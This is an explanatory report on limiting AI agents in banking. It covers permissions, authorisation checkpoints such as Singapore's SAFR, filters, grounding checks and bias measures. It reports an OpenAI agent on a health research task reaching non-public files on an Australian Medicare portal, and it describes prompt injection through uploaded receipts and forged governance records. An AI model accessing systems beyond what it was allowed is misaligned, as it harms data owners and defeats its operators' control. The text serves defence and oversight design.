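Limits on subject matter are the hardest to enforce, because software has permissions for databases and payments but none for topics. Limits on action-space are usually easier, since a developer can list an agent's tools and remove some. The exception is what IMDA calls a computer use agent, whose main tool is an ordinary computer and browser. It can reach anything a person could with them, so a developer can tell little about what it can do from a list of its tools. The deployer has to restrict the accounts and websites it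 can use instead.

### Ways to enforce a limit

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. IMDA recommends the same for agents and suggests building them around separate functions. The bank could split its assistant into three agents, one for each job. The agent that answers questions would have no connection to the payment system, so a fault in it could not move money. IMDA adds that an agent should not have more authority than the person who authorises it. By analogy, a customer service agent should be able to open only the account of the customer it is talking to.

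A check at the tool examines each action just before it happens. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a design in which every action an agent attempts must pass through an authorisation layer between the agent and the outside world. The layer first converts the action into one standard form, so that identical actions get the same decision under the same policy and circumstances. The conversion matters because a check that only compares the number in the amount field with 100 would let through a refund of 99 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth well over £200. The layer is impossible to bypass, as *Faramesh* claims, only if the bank leaves no other connection to the payment system. The paper does not show that the design has reduced losses anywhere.

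In a fixed workflow, a program decides the order of the steps and calls the model only for those that involve language. For a refund, the program could ask the model which charge the customer means, look for a duplicate in the ledger, check for earlier refunds of the same charge, and then pay. The model cannot skip the ledger check. IMDA considers this more robust than telling an agent to follow the same sequence. But the workflow handles only the cases its designers thought of, so a customer with an unusual complaint has to wait for a member of staff.

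Credentials are the digital keys that let a program into another system, and they can expire. IMDA advises that an agent's authority should last only for a set time or session and that the agent should not be able to pass it on. If the refund agent's key works for one account for ten minutes, an attacker who takes over the conversation gets only that access. Many organisations will find this hard to arrange because current authorisation systems usually grant fixed permissions in advance and work poorly for agents that serve many people or start other agents. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, offers a simple version in its coding agent CodeBuddy, where a user's permission to edit files expires when the session ends.

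Under refusal by default, the system allows only actions on an approved list and refuses everything else. It also refuses when the check itself fails. IMDA recommends this approach when human approvers are unreachable or an agent tries something that no approval policy covers. It protects the bank's money but makes its service less reliable, since every refund stops if the approval system goes down.

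A list of approved commands also needs careful wording. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a user might approve a command that fetches a page of documentation. A later command could begin the same way but add an instruction that writes an unexpected file. A check that matched only the opening words would allow both, so CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval when a familiar command looks suspicious.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

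If the bank writes "never refund more than £100" in the assistant's standing instructions, the model processes that sentence as part of the same stream of text as the customer's messages. The instruction makes a £500 refund less likely but does not rule it out.

Other text can push that probability back up. A customer might insist that a manager has already agreed to an exception, or an attacker might hide a fake instruction from the bank in an uploaded receipt, a technique called prompt injection. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns that users may bypass safeguards written into the prompt and that the agent may "forget" them. Teams also tend to word these safeguards differently, so two agents at the same bank may have different rules.

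A cap enforced by the payment software applies no matter what anyone writes to the assistant, but only as long as the assistant cannot change the cap. If the assistant has administrator access to the system that stores the cap, the cap works only if the assistant follows an instruction to leave it unchanged.

The bank should still write the instruction. Without it, the assistant may promise a customer £300, fail to pay it, and then have to explain why.

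### Measuring how often an agent follows policy

Some policies can only be given to the bank's assistant as instructions, so the bank needs to know how often the assistant follows them. IMDA advises testing whether an agent follows its procedures and whether it asks for human approval when it should. It also recommends repeating these tests, with small changes to the inputs, in conditions close to real use.

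Repeated runs can reveal failures that a single run misses. If an agent follows the refund policy on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of following the policy eight times in a row. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the agent will follow the policy consistently.

Tests that find no failures can also be misleading. If the bank runs 300 realistic trial refunds and finds no policy breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300) at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At 20 refunds a minute, that would be 12 breaches an hour. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 refunds breach policy, the bank would need about 30,000 trials with no breaches.

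Hard limits also let the bank measure attempted breaches once the system is live. Each time the payment software rejects a refund above £100, it logs the attempt, and the bank can check whether attempts become more common after a model update. The log omits breaches of rules that no software checks, such as a rule that the assistant must mention the complaints procedure whenever it refuses a refund.

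A bank can't safely rely on a breach rate measured elsewhere, because the rate depends on the model, the tools and the wording of the policy. None of the three companies described later in this section gives a breach rate in its account.

### SAFR's checkpoint between decision and execution

On 3 July 2026, MAS published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS wrote it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The framework is for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or settling insurance claims.

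SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it also creates no supervisory expectations and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. A bank in Singapore can ignore SAFR without penalty, but MAS, under its broader guidelines on AI risk, will still expect the bank to control its agents.

The paper responds to a gap in timing. Banks test models before launch and audit decisions afterwards, but often check nothing at the moment an agent acts. SAFR puts a checkpoint there. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four components, and Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, adds technical detail. If the hypothetical bank used the framework, a £40 refund would go through these steps:

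1. The assistant decides to pay the refund but cannot pay it directly. It first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope lists the tools the assistant has called, the data it has retrieved and the checks it has made.
2. The checkpoint compares the assistant's identity with a register of approved agents. This happens before any other evaluation.
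3. The checkpoint retrieves the relevant rules from a controls repository. These may come from the law, the bank's policies, the terms of the product or the customer's own instructions. Here they would include the £100 cap and the daily total.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed refund with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
5. An audit log records the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and the time each stage took. The log only accepts additions, and it shows signs of any tampering.

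The engine would probably execute a £40 refund of a duplicate charge automatically. It might escalate a £300 refund to staff and deny a payment to somebody else's account. It might "observe" a £90 refund to a new customer, which means letting the refund go ahead but flagging it for later attention.

The bank has to set the boundaries between these outcomes. Boksic lists five factors to consider: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Reversibility should probably matter most in choosing between "observe" and "escalate". An observed payment has already left the bank by the time anyone looks at it, so if it is irreversible, the flag can only help with the investigation.

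SAFR also combines deterministic authorisation checks and exposure limits with checks on the quality of the agent's evidence, which are often probabilistic. A bank that installs the whole framework will still have some controls that can err in the same way as the agent.

The envelope is a particular weak point because the agent fills it in. Boksic notes that the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could make an agent submit a false but self-consistent record. His article, published on Treblle's site, recommends keeping an independent record of traffic between programs. Treblle sells software that does this and would benefit from the advice, but the advice is sound. If the assistant reports in the envelope that it found a duplicate charge, the checkpoint should verify this in the ledger itself.

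According to Fintech News Singapore, developers can install SAFR either by building an agent to produce the envelope before each action or by adding a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. A gateway seems safer for an agent bought from a supplier, since it does not rely on the agent to produce the envelope. But the network must route every call through the gateway, because any call that bypasses it also bypasses the checkpoint.

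Companies have used the framework for payments, document review in wealth management and drafting client material. These uses suggest it is practical, but they do not show how many bad actions it stops. American firms are building similar controls without a regulator leading the effort. PYMNTS reports that Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched a system for controlling agents in May 2026, with six banks helping to build it and two institutions testing it.

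### Three companies' accounts of their own limits

IMDA publishes case studies that companies have contributed about their own systems. These are useful as examples of design, but they do not test effectiveness, and the companies have an interest in looking careful.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put every type into one of three tiers:

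| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, corrections to accounting settings | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

A reviewer also checks a sample of tier 1 actions biweekly. Dayos reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but does not give an error rate for any tier.

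The method is good, but the top row is worth rechecking. Dayos treats tier 1 actions as fully reversible. It can reset a password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, the impostor may already have read confidential emails. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help when the user is the impostor. A bank that copies these tiers should check whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

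Dayos's agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If that judgement decides the tier, the agent could get too much autonomy when it misreads a ticket. It is safest to give the agent no permission to make security changes, whatever tier it assigns.

Bank of Singapore, the private banking subsidiary of the large Singaporean bank OCBC, has to document how its clients acquired their wealth. It uses agents to draft the memos from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. The agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and they cannot make decisions about clients. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo. These limits keep an agent from accepting a client on its own, but they do not ensure that the memo includes everything important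 from the documents. A reviewer who sees only the memo could miss an omission.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several limits in a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that is valid only for that cycle. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A secure area of the hardware, separate from the agent, checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same area holds salaries and bank details, so the agent receives only reference codes.

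This is the strictest of the three designs, and its payroll ceiling is a clear example of a limit on a total over time. But a ceiling can't detect errors that cancel out. If the agent overpaid one employee by £1,000 and underpaid another by the same amount, the total would still be right. The other limits in the credential, such as the contribution rates, have to catch these errors. The company says that keeping personal data away from the agent eliminates the risk of a leak from the agent by design. That seems fair for data the agent never receives, but withholding the data doesn't ensure that employees get the right pay.

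### What a refund limit can cost

With a cap of £100 per refund and a maximum speed of 20 refunds a minute, the bank can work out its exposure before anything goes wrong:

- largest loss per minute = 20 × £100 = £2,000
- largest loss per day with no daily total = £2,000 × 1,440 minutes = £2.88 million
- time to reach a £10,000 daily total = £10,000 ÷ £2,000 = 5 minutes

On its own, the cap on each refund would allow a loss of nearly £3 million a day, even though it looks strict. The daily limit on total refunds keeps that loss to £10,000, however fast the assistant pays and whatever has gone wrong with it.

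That bound depends on how the software keeps the total. If the total resets at midnight, a fault that starts at 11.55 pm can pay out £10,000 before midnight and another £10,000 in the five minutes after. Using a total over the previous 24 hours avoids this. Several copies of the assistant may also run at once, and if two of them check the total when £100 is left and both pay £100, the bank has spent £10,100. To prevent this, the payment software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

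The allowance also renews each day, so a fault that nobody notices for 30 days can cost £300,000 without ever exceeding the limit. The most a fault can cost is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days until someone finds it.

Setting the total too low delays correct payments. The bank's refunds average £40, so a daily limit of £10,000 covers only 250. If customers are normally owed 400 refunds a day, the limit will delay 150 correct payments a day, and staff will soon press for a higher one. If customers are normally owed 200, those refunds use £8,000, which leaves reasonable headroom.

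Limiting the assistant to two refunds a minute helps here without reducing the number of refunds the bank can pay on an ordinary day. The greatest possible loss falls to £200 a minute, so the assistant takes at least 50 minutes to reach £10,000. The maximum total loss is the same, but staff or an automatic halt have ten times as long to act.

### Whether hard limits cap harm

The refund example suggests a general argument: if a system cannot exceed a limit, the harm it does cannot exceed the limit either. The argument is strong for refunds and much weaker for most of the other things the assistant does. It relies on five premises:

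1. A program can recognise what the limit forbids.
2. Every route to the forbidden action passes through the check.
3. The check relies on true information.
4. Permitted actions cannot add up to a harm that the limit was meant to prevent.
5. The system does harm only through its own actions.

A program can recognise a refund above £100, but it can't reliably tell when a reply gives advice. Suppose a borrower asks whether to pause their loan payments. The assistant would be giving information if it explained that a pause is available and that interest will keep building up, but advice if it said the borrower ought to take the pause. It could also say that most people in the same position take one. That is phrased as a fact but works as a recommendation, and two lawyers might disagree about whether it counts as advice.

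The bank could have a second model judge each reply and accept that this model will sometimes be wrong. Or it could replace the vague rule with a narrower one that software can enforce, by limiting the assistant's replies about payment relief to pre-approved passages. The narrower rule is a hard limit, but the assistant couldn't help a borrower whose question the passages don't cover, and borrowers in difficulty often have unusual questions.

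An incident in Australia shows why an agent's routes to data matter. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed data on a government portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent hacked the portal and reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

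Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach, which angered officials. The government also had delays, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces through emails and text messages. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

Assigning an agent to "health research" sets its subject matter but does not limit what it can do, even if the job sounds like harmless reading. An agent that can send requests over the internet can try them on any site it can reach. Its operator could block every site outside an approved list at the network level, but a health researcher's list would reasonably include a health statistics portal. The portal's own permissions then have to keep the public files separate from the rest, and in June they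 did not. The bank should therefore limit where its own assistant can connect, and expect other organisations' agents to test the permissions on its customer website.

A check that every action passes through can still fail if any fact it relies on is false. The rule that allows refunds only for duplicate charges can fail if the assistant supplies the reason for the refund, because that reason may be false. The limit on the daily total would still hold, because the payment software counts the money itself.

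Small permitted actions can add up to harm that the limits miss. An assistant that may not refund £300 could refund the same customer £100 three times, and the payments would barely change the daily total. The bank can prevent this by also capping the total refunded to each customer and for each disputed charge. Actions that involve no money need separate limits. For example, the bank should cap the number of records the assistant can open in an hour, because looking up one customer's address is routine but looking up 100,000 could be the first step in a data breach.

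Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read account data and send emails to any address could leak the data, even if the bank considered each permission carefully. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data could travel through the whole system, a method called taint tracing. Here the map would show a path from a stranger's message, through the customer database, to an outside inbox. Removing either permission, or restricting emails to the customer's registered address, would close that path.

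The assistant can do harm without taking any action if staff act on what it writes. If they accept nearly all its recommendations on payment relief, refund caps and database permissions do not limit its influence over those cases. OCBC's memos carry a similar risk if reviewers come to approve whatever the agents draft. The bank could ask the assistant to set out the facts of each case without a recommendation, or could hide the recommendation until a member of staff has recorded a view. Either change would slow the work.

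Limits on action also don't prevent harm from failing to act, and they can make it worse. A borrower may miss a payment because the approval system is down and their request is stuck in a queue, even though every limit worked as the bank intended. Any default refusal of payment relief should therefore come with a deadline for a person to review the case.

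## Filters on what goes in and comes out

A refund cap does not limit what the bank's assistant writes, so the bank also needs filters on customers' messages and the assistant's replies. A filter's value depends on how much harmful text it catches and on how it affects the far larger number of harmless messages.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a borrower writes, "I've lost my job and I can't go on like this. Can I pause my loan?" This is probably an ordinary question about payment relief, but it could also come from someone who is thinking about suicide. A full set of filters would handle it in five steps:

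1. An input filter reads the message before the model does. It can hide an account number, reject the message or send it to a person.
2. The model drafts a reply, using the bank's payment relief policy and the borrower's loan record.
3. A source check compares the draft with those documents. If the policy allows a three-month pause and the draft promises six, this check should notice.
4. An output filter looks for text that the bank would not send even if it were accurate, such as another customer's details.
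5. The system passes the reply on, adds a qualification, has the model rewrite it, or blocks it and sends a standard message instead.

Many chat products display a reply word by word as the model writes it, which complicates step 4. A filter that checks only the finished reply makes the borrower wait, but one that checks the text as it appears may cut off a reply the borrower has already half read.

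Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe a similar pipeline at NatWest, a British bank. Its agent questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, and works out which team should help them. A commercial filter screens for harmful and manipulative content. The bank's own input filters block requests for products the agent may not discuss, questions about internal processes, and messages that are not in English. Another LLM looks for signs of vulnerability and directs vulnerable customers to a better route, such as a specialist team's phone line.

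In NatWest's tests, the input filters detected prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy, and the output filters detected invented content with over 95%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter because it combines missed attacks and wrongly blocked customers in one number. For example, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate if 1% of messages are harmful.

### The Singapore handbook's six controls

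The Association of Banks in Singapore lists six controls under filtering:

| Control | What the bank does | Where it acts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gives the model standing instructions, such as to cite sources and decline harmful requests | Model | A different draft |
| 2.2 | Adjusts the model's settings, such as temperature | Model | A different draft |
| 2.3 | Has the main LLM or a second model verify the output | Output | Reject the request, regenerate the reply or add a qualification |
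| 2.4 | Tests how similar the output is to the source data | Source check | Refuse the request, regenerate the reply or add a qualification |
| 2.5 | Screens the user's message | Input | Reject it, replace some words or have another LLM rephrase it |
| 2.6 | Configures the LLM's content filtering and tests different settings | Output | Depends on the product |

Controls 2.1 and 2.2 change what the model tends to write but don't check the result. A bank that buys a finished product may not be able to change the settings in 2.2. In control 2.3, the main LLM checks its own work, which may save money, but a model that misread the policy while drafting could misread it again while checking.

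Rephrasing under 2.5 also needs care, because an LLM that rephrased the borrower's message as "Can I pause my loan?" would remove the only sign of distress. The actions listed for these controls don't include sending a message to a person, because the handbook covers escalation under human review. A bank that built its filters from this list alone could easily omit escalation.

### Rules, classifiers and second models

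The handbook describes three types of filter. A rule-based filter searches for specific phrases or content and always responds in the same way. A model-based filter is a classifier, typically a small model, that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. An agentic filter uses a second LLM to judge the text against written criteria.

Rule-based filters take little computing power and behave predictably, but they miss unfamiliar wording. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a pattern-based filter caught 68.8% of violations in a set of deliberately difficult cases. Of the items it blocked, 73.3% were real violations.

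Classifiers can recognise wording that no rule covers, and a deployer can train one for a narrow job. *Fence* (2026) tests small filters for two financial applications, including one that keeps a cash-management chatbot on topic. *FinGuard* (2026) found that a small filter trained on financial rules outperformed a general model with 397 billion parameters on account and payment violations. The small filter's F1 score was 93 and the large model's was 73. F1 is high only when a filter catches most violations and most of its blocks are right. But the small filter did worse than some general-purpose filters on general safety tests, so a bank that uses such a filter may still need another for abuse and threats.

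A filter without specialised training can react to alarming words regardless of what the question is asking. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), one such filter blocked 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions (36%). Bank customers often ask questions like these, such as whether a brother paying the rent in cash counts as money laundering.

A second LLM is the most flexible option, since the bank can change its criteria by rewriting a sentence, but it can also block far too much harmless material. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) reports tests in which groups of AI agents debated academic and coding problems. An LLM judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the harmless debates, depending on the subject, while a trained classifier blocked none. These figures cover only harmless debates, so they don't show which of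 the two would catch more harmful material.

A stricter threshold reduces missed harm but increases false blocks, while switching to a better filter can reduce both. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gives results for five configurations on 2,000 conversation turns, 996 of which should have been blocked. One configuration missed 488 of these and wrongly blocked 87 legitimate turns, while another missed 20 and wrongly blocked 82.

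### Checking a reply against its sources

The simplest source check looks for the reply's words and figures in the documents. It works best when the source is a structured record. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) tests a check that matches text exactly or approximately and verifies arithmetic. On text written from structured records, the check caught 95% of the faulty replies, and 65% of its warnings were correct. On answers to free-text questions, it caught 91%, but only 21% of its warnings were correct. The bank could use this method for balances and due dates, but it would get many false warnings on explanations of policy.

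Similarity to a source is also a weak test of truth, because sentences that contradict each other can share almost every word, as in "You can pause payments for three months" and "You cannot pause payments for three months."

More elaborate methods assess meaning. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a second language model read the documents, the question and the reply. A probe then uses that model's internal activity to predict whether the documents support the reply. Given one supported and one unsupported reply, the probe scores the unsupported one worse about 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the reply, so it suits a bank that rents its LLM.

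Once a check has flagged a reply, the system can ask a model to repair it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows two limits of this approach. The detector missed 203 replies that human annotators had marked as containing invented content, so these were not repaired. The annotators had not marked about a fifth of the replies it flagged, and rewriting a reply that was already right can damage it.

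If the documents don't contain the answer, the assistant should reply "I don't know." In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) compared three models on 258 banking questions, some of which had no answer in the documents supplied. An untuned model gave that reply 4.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 20.2% and the researchers' own model 12.0%. They regard the first rate as unsafe and the second as excessive. Several of them work for Backbase, which sells banking software. The right rate depends on how many questions the documents can answer, so a bank can't adopt 12% as a target.

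### A medical test of off-the-shelf filters

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests about topics such as poisoning and overdose. LLMs drafted the requests, and people with medical backgrounds edited them to sound like plausible clinical questions. About 40% had a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. For comparison, the researchers used 1,000 harmless questions from American medical licensing exams.

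Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small open model from Meta, caught 98.6% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 46.0% and wrongly blocked 0.2%. One harmless question that the Meta model blocked asked how intensive care staff can stop a combination of sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing, and a poisoner's request might use many of the same words.

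The results for the other two filters, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, are inconsistent. The paper gives catch rates of 97.5% and 98.5% respectively, but the rates calculated from its counts are 96.6% and 94.9%. It also gives two false positive rates for ShieldGemma, 5.3% and 1.3%. These figures are too inconsistent for a hospital to rely on when choosing between the two filters. The paper's appendix also gives slightly lower false positive rates for Llama-Guard (6.4%) and OpenAI's tool (0.1%), but the contrast between those two tools remains.

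### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages (1%) are harmful and 99,000 are harmless, and that both filters perform as they did in the main results of the medical test.

| Result per day | Llama-Guard-3-1B | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 986 | 460 |
| Harmful messages missed | 14 | 540 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 7,326 | 198 |
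| Share of blocks that are right | 12% | 70% |

If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, the general formula is:

share of blocks that are right = (*p* × true positive rate) ÷ (*p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

The share of blocks that are correct falls as harmful messages become rarer. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, about 1% of the first filter's blocks are correct, compared with about 19% of the second's.

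The first filter catches 526 more harmful messages a day but wrongly blocks 7,128 more harmless ones, nearly 14 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing one harmful message does more damage than wrongly blocking 14 customers. That seems likely for requests about how to poison someone and unlikely for off-topic questions. The bank could also make blocks less disruptive, for example by having the first filter trigger a closer check by a second filter instead of blocking the message outright. This helps only if the second filter makes different mistakes.

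These rates may not hold for real traffic. Exam questions are full of drug names and doses, while most of the bank's customers ask about cards and payments, so the number of wrong blocks could be much lower. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of the filter blocked 6% to 15% of harmless prompts in two public tests of over-blocking, but about 4% to 5% of harmless queries from real traffic. Even the lower range would mean roughly 3,700 to 5,000 wrongly blocked messages a day at the bank. The catch rate may also change, because people who set out to misuse an assistant can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

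The bank can measure false blocks by running a new filter silently, recording what it would have blocked, and having staff label a sample. Misses are harder to measure. In the example, the first filter lets through about 91,700 messages a day, of which 14 are harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find no harmful ones.

### Turning clinicians' judgment into rules

Words like "unsafe" are hard to define, but experts can sometimes break them into smaller questions. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, did this for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules:

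- If the user may be in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include 988 or 911, the American crisis line and emergency number.
- If the user's distress or difficulty in coping is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose of a medicine it names, or instructions for taking it.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or endorse the behaviour.

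An LLM answers factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply names a medicine. A text search checks whether 988 or 911 appears. A program then applies the rules to sixteen facts and passes the reply, replaces it, or adds a line suggesting professional help. The researchers checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome.

They compared this system with an LLM judge, which used the same model and read the same rules but gave its verdicts directly.

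| Test | Rule system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Raised a false crisis alarm | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed a reply that needed a crisis number | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked a reply in a sample of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The judge's 55 mistakes are odd because the same model recognised the crisis number in 54 of those replies when asked about it directly. Splitting the judgment into separate factual questions avoided that error, but the rule system raised more false alarms overall. There were too few real violations to show whether either method misses fewer of them.

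The main drawback arose because the system assumes the most cautious answer when the LLM can't determine a fact. The researchers also used 500 borderline prompts, each judged harmless by at least four of seven existing filters. Revising the rules and questions raised the share of blocked replies to these prompts from 6% to 16%. Only 56 replies passed unchanged, and most of the rest gained a line suggesting professional help.

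Because the system gives reasons for every verdict, the researchers could trace most of the increase to rewording the questions put to the LLM, and could also test alternatives. Treating unknown facts as absent would have cut the blocks to 24 of 500, while sending every uncertain case to a person would have meant reviewing 431. The clinicians kept the cautious setting, although the study has no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for users.

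A regulated organisation might still prefer this design because it can explain a block and correct the rule behind it. But the verdicts depend on the accuracy of the sixteen facts, and an LLM supplies fifteen of them.

Other medical filters treat doubt the same way. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that labels a reply unsafe if missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. It also checks things a general filter would overlook, such as whether a cited guideline covers the patient. Its average F1 scores range from 82% to 87%, depending on the model's size.

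### Whether cautious chatbots push patients towards more care

Caution can also change what people do next. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at a public hospital in China in June and early July 2025. They randomly offered some patients an LLM chatbot before their appointments and compared them with other patients who saw the same doctors. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. When patients had access to the chatbot, they used it before about 17% of visits.

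Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change detectably, so the chatbot seems to have moved patients from medicines towards tests without increasing care overall.

The chatbot's advice was also more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of general medicines and 88% of those of antibiotics, but recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of liability. A harmful medicine could lead to a lawsuit against the developer, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. Six other models showed the same imbalance, although the share of medicine mentions that were unqualified recommendations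 ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers think this variation suggests that design choices, not medical evidence, determine how cautious a model is. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data and ability.

The experiment randomised access to a chatbot, not how cautious it was, so it can't show what a less cautious chatbot would have done. Patients may have accepted fewer medicines because they knew more. Fewer prescriptions may also have been a good result, since Chinese doctors have long overprescribed antibiotics.

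A hospital that adds its own warnings should check whether, taken together, they favor some options over others. If a filter attaches a caution to every medicine but to no tests, the advice as a whole may be unbalanced even if each caution is accurate.

### When blocking does harm

A block is harmful when the person needed an answer and gets nothing useful instead. Li and colleagues measured this by scoring replies to their dangerous requests on "safe helpfulness", meaning useful guidance without harmful detail. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the requests and scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. Putting Llama-Guard in front of it cut unsafe replies to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score fell to 1.3 because a standard refusal replaced the model's own careful answers. With a weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same filter cut unsafe replies from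 38.9% to 0.1%, which could well justify the loss of helpfulness.

Whether to use an input filter depends on the model behind it. If the model usually declines safely and points people to help, an output filter may be better because it can let those replies through. An input filter makes more sense when the model often gives dangerous answers, or when the message itself could trigger an action such as a payment.

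Filters can also block some groups of customers more than others. NatWest's rule against messages in languages other than English may make its filters more reliable, but it stops customers who struggle with English from using the agent, and some of them may have just lost money to a scam. The bank should at least direct them to a person who can help.

Wrongly blocking a question about opening hours does little harm if the customer can rephrase it, but a wrong block does much more harm when someone is trying to report fraud, ask about an overdose or avoid missing a loan payment. In those cases the filter should send the message to a person quickly, and the reply should include a phone number that works at that hour.

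A borrower who writes "I can't go on like this" needs someone to ask what they mean, and also needs to know how to apply for a payment pause. A filter that detects possible distress can alert trained staff while the assistant gives crisis contacts and approved information about payment relief. Refusing to help would fail the borrower whether or not they are in crisis.

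## How bias is defined and tested

Filters check one reply at a time, so they miss bias that appears only across many decisions. Suppose the bank's assistant recommends payment relief for 60% of borrowers in group A and 45% in group B. The assistant may be applying a stricter standard to group B, or a smaller share of that group may qualify.

### Three meanings of bias

| Kind of bias | What it means at the bank | Formula |
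|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | The same borrower gets a different recommendation when only the stated group changes | (pairs that favour A − pairs that favour B) ÷ all pairs tested |
| Unequal outcomes | One group gets relief less often | Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate |
| Unequal error rates | The assistant wrongly refuses qualified borrowers more often in one group | Wrong refusals ÷ all borrowers who qualify, calculated for each group |

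*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of emergency departments, lists four technical definitions of fairness: counterfactual fairness (the decision stays the same if the person's group changes), demographic parity (outcomes are equal across groups), equalised odds (error rates, including wrong approvals, are equal across groups) and calibration (a given score means the same thing in every group). For example, if the assistant rates borrowers as 70% likely to recover with relief, about 70% of them should recover in each group.

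Error rates are the hardest to measure because the bank has to know which borrowers really qualified. It never learns whether relief would have helped a refused borrower recover, so it needs experienced staff to judge a sample of cases.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 borrowers, and 60 in group A and 45 in group B qualify for relief. The table compares three possible assistants.

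| Assistant | Recommended in A (correctly) | Recommended in B (correctly) | Impact ratio | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 60 (60) | 45 (45) | 0.75 | Outcomes |
| Equalises outcomes | 60 (60) | 60 (45) | 1.00 | Wrong approvals: none in A, 15 of 55 unqualified borrowers in B |
| Approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified borrowers in both groups | 56 (48) | 47 (36) | 0.84 | Outcomes, and how far staff can trust a recommendation: 86% are right in A, 77% in B |

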